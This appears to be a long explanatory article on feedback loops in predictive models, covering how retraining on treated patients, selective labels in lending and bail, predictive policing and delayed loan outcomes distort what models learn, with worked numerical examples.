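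Retraining, the usual way to fix a calibration error, also removes the evidence of harm. If the cancer centre retrains its model on recent patients, the new version will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, with an AUC of 0.71 and perfect calibration on current data. Yet out of every 200 patients, the centre will still lose 20 whom its old policy would have saved. The new model is performatively stable, so further retraining will leave it unchanged.

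### Retraining on treated patients

Balcarcel and colleagues apply this kind of update to their two intensive-care examples. The life support is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital's model, trained on data from 2015 to 2020, estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies, as do others like them. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, its estimate for such patients drops to 0%.

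A patient who missed the cut-off by one percentage point in the first version misses it by ten in the second. ECMO technology might have improved enough in the meantime to lift these patients above 10%, but the hospital no longer produces the evidence to show it. Balcarcel and colleagues add that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but may benefit someone who has had a transplant and faces an equally high risk of death.

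Retraining can make a blood-pressure alarm for patients with sepsis underestimate their risk. When staff act on the alarm and a patient's blood pressure holds, the hospital's records show warning signs followed by a good outcome. A model retrained on those records will give similar patients a lower risk score, and if staff trust that score and wait, those patients will be in danger again. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the alarm's advice. If accuracy falls while most clinicians follow it, successful treatment may be the cause, and the hospital may have reason to use the alarm more widely.

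Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such loops with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. For the retraining test, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. After each period, they relabelled some correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if doctors had acted on the prediction and saved the patient, and retrained the model on the altered records. Each time, they set the model's cut-off to catch 90% of deaths.

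In the mildest version, 5% of correct alarms saved a life. After one retraining, specificity (the share of survivors whom the model correctly clears) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model would flag 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the journal version of the study, gives a range of losses for this test and two others. The losses are relative, so this drop of 17 percentage points counts as 39%.

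| What the hospital does | Measure | Relative loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains a mortality model once | Specificity | 9% to 39% | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Builds a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity | 8% to 15% | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Uses both models at once | Effective accuracy | 1% to 28% | 0.49 to 0.35 |

One model can distort another's training data when the outcomes they predict are related. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for the new mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When an alarm from the kidney model prevented an injury, it sometimes prevented the later death too, so the mortality model's developers would see a patient who looked very ill but survived. If half of the kidney model's correct alarms succeeded, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but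 its specificity dropped by 9 points.

When a hospital uses both models at once, acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other prediction out of date. If doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid this way, compared with 5,841 if they acted on 75%. *Effective accuracy* is a harsh measure because it counts every outdated prediction as a failure, including any that would still have turned out right.

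One assumption may also explain much of the large loss from a single retraining. Besides simulating lives saved, Vaid and colleagues turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of a low score. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the model at its original specificity flags 90 of those 100 and clears 396 of the 900 others. If 5% of the correct alarms save a life, four or five fewer deaths are recorded among flagged patients, while neglect adds about four deaths, all among patients with low scores. To catch 90% of deaths again, the hospital has to lower the cut-off into a range where nearly everyone survives, which produces many false alarms.

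The other results fit this explanation. Specificity averaged 0.60 over all rounds of retraining when the model had no influence and 0.48 when 5% of correct alarms saved a life. Raising that share to 50% lowered specificity only to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

Researchers tried adding data on which patients doctors had already treated because of a prediction, and separately tried dropping those patients from the training data. Neither remedy fully restored the model's performance, and both require a hospital to record when a prediction changed someone's care. Models that diagnose an existing condition, such as an ovarian tumour, mostly avoid this problem.

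### False alarms that come true

In the Vaid simulation, most of the altered records came from correct alarms that saved lives. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines false alarms that lead to deaths. In its scenario, a model predicts death for an intensive-care patient who would have survived with treatment. The doctor switches to palliative care, the patient dies, and the records show a correct prediction. If the model instead wrongly predicts survival, the patient receives treatment and dies anyway, so the records still show the error.

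Researchers used 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, and set the cut-off so that the model initially flagged 20% of survivors. They then updated the model dozens of times on records in which they had relabelled its false alarms as deaths. On a separate set of unaltered records, the false-positive rate kept rising while the AUC barely changed. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order of risk, but more and more survivors scored above the cut-off.

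A hospital in this position would have trouble noticing the rise in false positives. After every update, Adam and colleagues chose a new cut-off to bring the false-positive rate back to 20% on the data the hospital would have. Many false alarms counted as correct in those data, so the measured rate looked fine even as the rate rose among patients the model had not affected.

They also replayed about two decades of records in order. A model updated on unaltered records did best. One trained on the earliest records and never updated did worse, and one updated on altered records did worst. Refitting on only the most recent year was one of the most harmful ways to update, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system. Keeping all the old data slowed the damage, because the original records were still correct.

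The most extreme version assumes that doctors follow every prediction. With 1,000 patients and 100 expected deaths, the model would raise 180 false alarms, and if all of those patients died, deaths would rise to 280. A hospital would notice that increase without calculating an AUC. When doctors were more sceptical, the harm was much smaller but could be harder to detect. If one in ten of the falsely flagged patients died, there would be 18 extra deaths, which is about two standard deviations above normal and could be mistaken for chance variation between years.

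### Evidence from a hospital ward

There is little evidence from hospitals that use such models. Some of the most direct comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where, since October 2020, a system called CHARTwatch has warned staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed.

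Colacci and colleagues then used these observations to simulate retraining. In the version closest to CHARTwatch, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. They concluded that contaminated outcomes would lower the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up.

This is far milder than the losses in the Vaid simulation, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. The Toronto figure is for AUC, which barely changed in the Adam simulation even as false alarms multiplied. The chance that an alert saves a patient is also hard to observe on a ward. Clinicians and chart reviewers can judge whether an alert led to treatment, but unless they can compare similar patients who had no alert, they have to guess what would have happened without it.

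Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert and no bad outcome, and found that this may reduce the contamination. Most of those alerts may have been false alarms, though, and once these patients are removed, every alerted patient left in the data has a bad outcome. A model trained on those data may still rank patients well, but it will exaggerate the risk for anyone who resembles the alerted patients.

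Not retraining can also hurt performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* concerns outside changes, such as the pandemic, rather than a model's own influence. A model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, and retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893. That gain of about 0.02 is similar to the largest loss that Colacci and colleagues would expect from a single contaminated retraining. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and tasks differ, but it suggests that a hospital can't assume that either retraining or not retraining is safe.

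### What knowledge of the treatment adds

A clinic that knows how well its treatment works can correct for much of the distortion. If trials have shown that the heart drug halves the risk, then 20 heart attacks among 100 treated patients imply about 40 without the drug, as the model predicted. If there had been 30 heart attacks, the clinic would have reason to check whether patients were taking the drug or the model had missed a change in the population.

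Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, turned this reasoning into formulas. They first estimate E, the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the model causes by changing who gets treatment:

E = (effect on those treated now × share treated now) − (effect on those treated before × share treated before)

At the heart clinic, the drug lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in the half of patients who take it, and nobody took it before, so E is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. If D is the overall rate of heart attacks and d is the share of all patients who had one without being on the high-risk list, the corrected sensitivity is

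1 − d/(D − E)

With D = 0.15 and d = 0.05, this gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 80%, compared with 67% from the uncorrected data. A similar formula raises specificity from 53% to 60%. With a single cut-off, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the correction raises it from 0.60 back to the original 0.70.

Among low-risk patients, 90% stay well both before and after deployment, because the clinic treats them as it always did. This figure therefore needs no correction. A change in it would suggest that something other than the drug was affecting outcomes.

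Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas in four simulated settings. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the observed share of correct alerts by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The same was true even when a new medical test arrived at the same time as the model and also led to more treatment.

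The method covers yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. It also requires an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. If the heart clinic believed that the drug lowered the risk by 10 points when the true figure was 20, the corrected AUC would be 0.66, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that the model's performance had declined.

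Even with a perfect correction, the clinic learns only how well the model predicts what would happen if the model were not used. Whether patients are better off depends on E, which the clinic had to supply itself. If the cancer centre had known that radiotherapy adds 20 points to the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours, it could have predicted the harm before deploying the model.

Treatment can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that data from treated patients favour a model that gives its highest scores to people whom the treatment doesn't help, because those people still have the bad outcome.

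Suppose one group has a 40% risk that treatment cuts to 10%, and an equally large group has a 30% risk that treatment doesn't affect. Among untreated patients, a model that ranks the first group as higher risk has an AUC of 0.55, and a model that ranks the second group as higher risk has an AUC of 0.45. Among treated patients, the first model's AUC is 0.34 and the second's is 0.66. A hospital that compared the models on treated patients would therefore pick the second. If it could treat only half of its patients and chose those ranked as higher risk, it would treat the group that gains nothing from treatment.

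Chen and colleagues correct for this with data from randomised trials. They reweight the treated patients to resemble the untreated ones, using estimates of each patient's risk without treatment and of the treatment's effect. In their tests, this method identified the better model more reliably than using the untreated patients alone, because it used more data.

Ordinary hospital records often can't provide those estimates. Many hospitals decide who gets extra help by a fixed rule, such as a score above 10 on the LACE index, which measures a discharged patient's risk of being readmitted soon. If a hospital phones everyone above 10 after discharge and nobody else, its records contain no high-scoring patients who went without a call, so statistical methods that compare similar patients with and without the call can't be used.

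## When the decision determines which outcomes are seen

A hospital that phones every high-scoring patient still finds out which of them come back. With selective labels, the decision leaves some cases with no outcome to observe. A bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a court can't find out whether a defendant it kept in jail until trial would have turned up.

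### Errors that leave no record

A lender's accounts show the loss when a borrower defaults, but nothing records that a refused applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that lending to someone who defaults mostly hurts the lender, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant. The lender's records therefore leave out the mistakes that mostly hurt applicants.

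Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of them miss their court date. The records show that 90% of those released attended, but not whether the other 300 would have. The court decided correctly in 930 cases if all 300 would have missed their date, but in only 630 if all of them would have attended. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, and a developer could document it with figures that leave out everyone the system turned away.

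D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions. Among the borrowers the loan officers had approved, he could check whether those the model would have refused had defaulted, and so whether the model would avoid bad loans. Applicants the officers had refused had no repayment record, so he couldn't tell whether the model would find good borrowers the officers had missed.

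Checks for discrimination can fail in the same way. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose a bank approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 30% in another. If it checks only the people it accepted, the approval rate will be 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a check limited to accepted applicants always shows perfect equality.

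### The hot stove effect

Organisation researchers described a similar trap long before the current work on machine learning. Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold by Fujikawa in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but won't jump on a cold one either.

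People tend to repeat what worked and avoid what didn't, so they soon find out if an option is worse than its first results suggested, but never learn if it is better, because they have stopped trying it. For example, a bank that is too optimistic about taxi drivers will lend to them, see the defaults and correct its estimate, while a bank that is too pessimistic will refuse them and stay pessimistic.

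*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying an option less after bad results, even without abandoning it, biases estimates of its value downward. In one example, an option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. If the first two average +1, the ten extra results bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the single extra result brings it up only to −2/3. The first two results are equally likely to average above or below zero, so the final estimate is too low on average, at −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. If learners gave up completely after a below-zero start, the average estimate would be −0.235.

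These learners average the results they have seen, which is not an error of reasoning. Denrell also considered ideal Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight. Their estimates are right on average, but under standard assumptions most of these learners still underestimate the option. The bias fades as results accumulate, but a bank that has stopped lending to a whole category of people gets no new results for that category.

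Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online overview of the research, describes a study of chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. They later took on less debt and invested less than other managers. That fits the theory, although they may also have learned something true about risk from a bankruptcy.

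### How patrols can follow their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Some of the crimes in its data come from residents' calls, and others from officers on patrol. An area without patrols adds no crimes of the second kind to the data, however much crime it has. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the consequences using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

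One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each past crime in A and a black ball for each past crime in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn.

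The share of red balls is thus both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there tomorrow.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, so that each should get half the patrols. The urn settles on a random split instead. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The first discoveries matter most. One crime found in A makes the count 2 to 1, so the officer goes to A two days out of three and is more likely to find further crimes there. With larger starting counts, the result varies less around the starting share. If the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones, A will, on average, keep getting three-quarters of the patrols. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. The police never learn that the areas are equal, because each crime adds one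 ball no matter how many patrols it took to find it.

Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that its share tends to 100% with probability 1. This happens because B's balls multiply slightly faster than A's, and the advantage compounds.

This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if an urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share would take more than 350 years of daily patrols to reach even 60%. With crime rates this close, a real police force would see the effects of its starting data and early luck long before it saw the limit. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, when patrols are more frequent, or when the software discards old data.

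### What reports from residents change

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports act as a check on the loop. Let a and b be the crime rates in the two areas, and let w be the weight on crimes that officers discover, which leaves 1 − w for reports. If reports reflect the true crime rates, the long-run share x of patrols in A is the one that reproduces itself:

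x = a(wx + 1 − w) / [a(wx + 1 − w) + b(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)]

With equal crime rates, any weight on reports at all brings the split to 50%. With unequal rates, the police still send too many patrols to the area with more crime, but the error can be small:

| Crime rates in A and B | Weight on reports | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | None | 52.4% | 100% |
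| 10% and 11% | One tenth | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| 10% and 11% | Half | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 30% | Half | 75% | 82.3% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports weaken the loop without removing it, and that the error grows as the areas differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Reports also have their own biases. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports will understate crime there.

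Their correction discards some of the discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, they would find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and keep 9 from each. With this change, the urn converges to the true ratio. Reports don't need to be discarded in this way, and those from the area without a patrol that day count in full.

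A police force could apply the correction by filtering the data it feeds into its software, without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol, a commercial system, in simulations of two areas of Oakland, one of which should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's forecasts varied widely from run to run. With the filter, they stayed near the correct share but were still noisy. The simulated crimes were based on estimates of drug use, and officers always found them at the true rate. The correction may not work if officers search people more readily in one area than in the other.

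### A field trial in Los Angeles

A randomised trial in Los Angeles gave more reassuring results, but for a system that learned from different data. Mohler, Short and colleagues ran the trial in three police divisions, starting in November 2011 (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random each day, had picked the boxes, and the officers didn't know which.

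*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests under the two methods. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of those arrested under each method, and the total number of arrests in each division hardly changed. Inside the boxes, however, there were 326 arrests on the algorithm's days and 169 on the analysts', after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions, but in the third they were 8.5% on the algorithm's days and 14.9% on the analysts'.

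The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so the extra arrests never entered its data. If it had learned from arrests, the extra ones would have led it to send more patrols to the same places, as in the urn. Brantingham and colleagues accept that there may be reason for pessimism about systems that use arrests, or offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

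The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated in the same streets and any gradual distortion of the crime records would have affected both. It also couldn't show whether arrests were biased to begin with, or whether officers stopped and searched more people without arresting them. Brantingham and Mohler had worked on the original trial of the forecasting method. The case for runaway patrols rests on mathematics and simulation, while the best field evidence against them comes from a system that lacked the main condition for them.

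### Retraining on accepted applicants

In research on performative prediction, repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough to each new version. That result assumes the developer sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, showed that retraining only on accepted cases can go as wrong as the range of available models permits, even when people don't respond to the model at all.

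Their example can be read as a lending problem. Every applicant would repay, but the bank doesn't know this. A feature X is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The bank uses a logistic model with one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, which sets how strongly X = +1 counts in an applicant's favour. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which treats everyone alike. But if the bank starts with any θ above 0, it lends only to applicants with X = +1. They all repay, so when the bank retrains the model, the best fit to its data is θ = B. If B is 5, the model gives the refused applicants, all of whom would repay, a 0.7% chance of repaying.

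The example is contrived because its model has no constant term, so it can't simply predict that everyone will repay, as an ordinary credit model could. The example proves that the worst case is possible, but it doesn't show how often anything like it happens.

The proposed remedy uses the features of refused applicants, which the bank does have. For each of them, it sets a range that must contain the person's true chance of repaying, such as 45% to 75%. It then scores every candidate model by its actual loss on accepted applicants plus its loss on refused ones under the least favourable values in those ranges, and picks the model with the lowest total. For a logistic model, one round of this training differs from training on complete data by at most

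(R/γ) × average of (width of the range for refused applicants, 0 for accepted ones)

where R is the largest size of an applicant's features and γ is the curvature of the loss. If the bank refuses 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the width is 1 and the average is 0.4. Narrowing the ranges to 0.1 cuts the limit to a tenth of that. Over many rounds the errors add up to a limited total if people respond weakly enough, as with other errors in retraining.

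The bank can narrow the ranges by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. If the chance of repaying changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features, and accepted applicants one unit away from a refused applicant repay 60% of the time, the refused applicant's chance is between 45% and 75%. In a lending simulation based on US credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues reduced the average range to about 8 points. Their method came closer to the stable model than any other they tested, including training on accepted applicants alone. When they set the assumed rate of change 50% too high, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but the loss stayed the same.

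A bank that always applies a fixed cut-off can't check this assumption using its accepted applicants, because repayment might change abruptly just below the cut-off. The researchers also tried accepting a few applicants at random to estimate the rate of change.

### Accepting some cases at random

Accepting some people at random is the most direct way to learn the outcomes of those a policy would refuse, but it costs money. IBM Research (2021), in slides on selective labels, describes the choice as a trade-off between the cost of decisions made while learning and their future benefit.

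The bank from the first section earns €800 on a repaid loan and loses €9,200 on a default. Suppose 1,000 people a year apply from a group with an estimated risk of 10%. The bank would lose €200 per loan on average, so it refuses them all. But the estimate is uncertain, and the true risk is equally likely to be 4% or 16%. If the bank lends to 100 of them at random, it should expect to lose €20,000. A hundred loans will usually be enough to tell a risk of 4% from one of 16%. There is an even chance that the risk is 4%, in which case the bank can make €400 on each later loan, or €400,000 a year. The experiment therefore looks well worth its cost, though the bank must wait a year or more for the results.

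Experimenting can also harm borrowers. If the true risk is 16%, about 16 in every 100 borrowers will default on loans that the bank expected to lose money on, and they may have trouble borrowing again. Two people with identical applications also get different answers because of a lottery. Refusing to experiment harms people too, since 96% of the refused applicants might have repaid, though nobody can identify them. A lender can limit the harm by making small loans, or by accepting only people just below the cut-off, but it then learns little about larger loans and weaker applicants.

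The objection is much stronger in bail decisions, because a judge who releases a defendant at random, against their own assessment of the danger, exposes other people to a risk they never agreed to take.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts can learn about the defendants some judges would detain without running an experiment, because other judges release more people. If the court assigns cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 108 of those released miss their court date. A strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 56 of those miss it. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 52 extra missed dates. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 26% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release would miss their date.

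The method adds no new risk for the public, and the records often exist already. It depends on an injustice, though, since some of those defendants are in jail only because they were assigned to the strict judge. If a court used the comparison to make its judges more consistent, it would also lose this source of evidence. The comparison also gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. If cases aren't assigned randomly, the lenient judge may have had easier ones.

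### Working with bounds

A third approach is to calculate the best and worst results that the missing outcomes allow, as with the court that was right in somewhere between 630 and 930 cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release people on a signature or demand cash bail. In about half of the 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

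For one comparison, the missing outcomes turn out not to matter. Let r be the share of all defendants who go free on a signature and then misbehave, b the share who get cash bail, and p the unknown share who would misbehave if released on a signature. Of those who get cash bail, p − r would have misbehaved, so b − (p − r) got it unnecessarily. Adding the two kinds of error gives

error rate = r + b − (p − r) = 2r + b − p

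Random assignment makes p the same, apart from chance, with and without the score. So p cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other, and the difference depends only on r and b, which the court can observe. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Judges demanded cash bail in about 25% of hearings both with and without the score.

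Nobody in the trial followed the score automatically, so the researchers could only put bounds on the results of doing so. The uncertain cases are those in which the judge demanded cash bail and the score recommended release. They made up 9.4% of hearings in which the judge was not shown the score. If both kinds of error count equally, a formula from D'Amour puts the uncertainty in the difference in error rates at twice that share, or about 19 percentage points. Using both halves of the trial narrows the range. The bounds were tight enough to show that following the score alone would have produced more errors than the judges made on missed court dates and new violent crime. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, often for people who would have caused no trouble.

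Such a trial is easier to defend than random release, because a judge still decides every case. But its conclusion depends on how much weight each type of error gets. Equal weights count an unnecessary demand for bail as no worse than a missed court date, but a defendant who can't pay might consider the bail demand worse.

Bounds can also be too wide to support a conclusion. An institution that changes its policy only when the bounds are conclusive will keep refusing the people it refuses now, so the old error goes uncorrected, as in the hot stove effect. Liu, Molinari and Velez partly address this problem with a test for whether an existing algorithm can be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet applied the test to real data.

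### When experts fill the gaps

In some fields, none of these remedies is enough. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who reached hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could tell whether they would have recovered, mostly because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because another condition had ended their treatment. It would be indefensible to keep a random selection of these patients on life support against their families' wishes just to learn their outcomes.

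Developers have often counted patients whose treatment was stopped as failures to recover. A model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes gave quite different estimates for those whose treatment was stopped. Bringing these estimates closer to the experts' generally made predictions worse for patients with known outcomes.

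*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a related remedy, which uses cases where experts consistently make the same decision to fill in missing outcomes. This requires few resources and puts nobody at additional risk. It works if the experts agree because they are right. But if they all wrongly believe that a certain kind of patient never recovers, and so withhold treatment, the model will learn that belief as fact, and none of those patients will survive to show that it is wrong.

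## What happens when outcomes arrive late

With selective labels, some outcomes never become known. A bank that lent to everyone would avoid that problem, but it would still make new loans while waiting for the results of earlier ones. The wait makes the bank's records look better than they should, can turn sensible corrections into overcorrections, and slows learning.

### Recent loans dilute the record

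Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans in its first year and 3,000 in its second. One borrower in ten defaults, always in the second year of the loan. At the end of year two, 100 of the first 1,000 borrowers have defaulted, and none of the other 3,000 has had time to. The lender counts 100 defaults in 4,000 loans, or 2.5%, which is a quarter of the true rate.

Suppose the lender adopted a new model at the start of year two, and 15% of the loans made with it will default. The count at the end of year two is still 100 in 4,000. The difference appears only in year three, when 450 of these borrowers default instead of 300.

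Rapid growth can hide defaults on earlier loans. Suppose a lender made 4,000 loans in its first two years, and 550 of them have defaulted by the end of year three. If it makes 9,000 more loans in year three and none has defaulted yet, its default rate is 550 in 13,000, or 4.2%. If it makes no new loans, the rate is 550 in 4,000, or 13.8%. A lender can therefore see its default rate jump when it stops growing, and blame that year's economy for defaults on loans it made earlier.

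Dilution can also distort the next model. If the lender launched a phone app in year two, everyone who borrowed through it did so recently, and none of them has defaulted yet. A model trained to count unfinished loans as good will rate app users as almost free of risk. The lender may then approve more of them, which adds more loans too recent to have defaulted.

### Comparing loans of the same age

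A lender can avoid dilution by grouping loans by when it made them and comparing the groups at the same age. In the example, it would compare the old and new loans in their first year and find no defaults in either group. This removes the false reassurance of the 2.5%, but the lender still has to wait another year to learn about the new model.

Cohorts are more useful when some loans go bad early. At the bank in FICO's example, 2.5% of loans had gone bad after 12 months. If 3.5% of the next cohort went bad in that time, the bank would have a warning a year before the 24-month result. It would not yet know whether more borrowers would default in total or the same number were defaulting sooner. Early stand-ins for late outcomes generally have this problem.

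Statisticians call a loan *censored* if the lender knows only that it has not defaulted so far. The standard way to handle such loans is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each loan for as long as the lender has observed it. The method estimates the chance of default in each period among the loans that reached that period. It then multiplies the chances of not defaulting in each period to estimate the chance that a loan gets through all of them without default.

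To illustrate the method, suppose that 20 of 1,000 older loans default in their first year and 98 of the remaining 980 default in their second. Another 3,000 newer loans have completed only their first year, during which 60 defaulted.

| | Loans observed | Defaults | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
| Second year | 980 | 98 | 10% |

The estimated chance of default within two years is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. Dividing the 178 defaults by all 4,000 loans would give 4.5%.

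The second-year figure comes entirely from the older loans. If a new model has made the newer loans riskier in their second year, the estimate will be too low. The method also assumes that loans that drop out of the data early would have performed like the rest. If the safest borrowers tend to refinance with another bank, those who remain are riskier than the original group, and the estimate will be too high.

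### Correcting on old information

Delay also causes trouble when a lender tries to fix a problem. Imagine that it wants 6% of its loans to default, but its current rules produce 7%. Every quarter it tightens or loosens the rules in proportion to the latest error it can see. If x(t) is the error in the loans it makes in quarter t, k is the share of the observed error that it corrects, and d is the delay in quarters, then

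x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The error dies out only if k is above 0 and below 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))). This limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one quarter and 0.618 with a delay of two. A lender that corrects 80% of the error is well within the first limit, inside the second and beyond the third. If its rules had been producing 7% for some time, the default rates would be:

| Quarter | No delay | Delay of one quarter | Delay of two quarters |
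|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00% | 7.00% | 7.00% |
| 1 | 6.20% | 6.20% | 6.20% |
| 2 | 6.04% | 5.40% | 5.40% |
| 4 | 6.00% | 5.72% | 4.44% |
| 8 | 6.00% | 5.85% | 8.15% |
| 13 | 6.00% | 6.22% | 2.80% |

With a delay of two quarters, the lender sees a default rate of 7% three times in a row, because all three results come from loans it made under the old rules. It tightens by 0.8 points each time, a total of 2.4 points to correct an error of 1 point. When it finally sees the effect, it loosens too much in response.

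The limit is the value of k at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. A steady wave that repeats every P quarters changes from one quarter to the next by up to 2·sin(π/P) times its height, so k must equal 2·sin(π/P) to sustain it. The delayed correction arrives at the right time to do this only if P = 2(2d+1), which gives the formula. With a delay of two quarters, the wave repeats every ten quarters, and a lender could easily mistake it for a business cycle.

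Smaller corrections keep the default rate from swinging more and more widely. If the lender corrects only 20% of the observed error each quarter, the default rate falls to 6.04% after six quarters and never drops below 5.96%. Reviewing the rules more often without making smaller corrections makes the swings worse. With a delay of 12 months, the swings grow if the lender corrects more than 100% of the error at each annual review, 35% at each quarterly review or 13% at each monthly review.

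A lender can also record which rules applied to each loan. It would then know that the second and third reports of 7% came from loans made under the old rules, and could leave the new rules alone until their results arrived. People who act on delayed feedback often fail to allow for earlier corrections whose effects have not yet appeared. Even a careful lender has to estimate the effect of each change, whereas the equation assumes that every correction has exactly the intended effect.

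### What delay costs a learner

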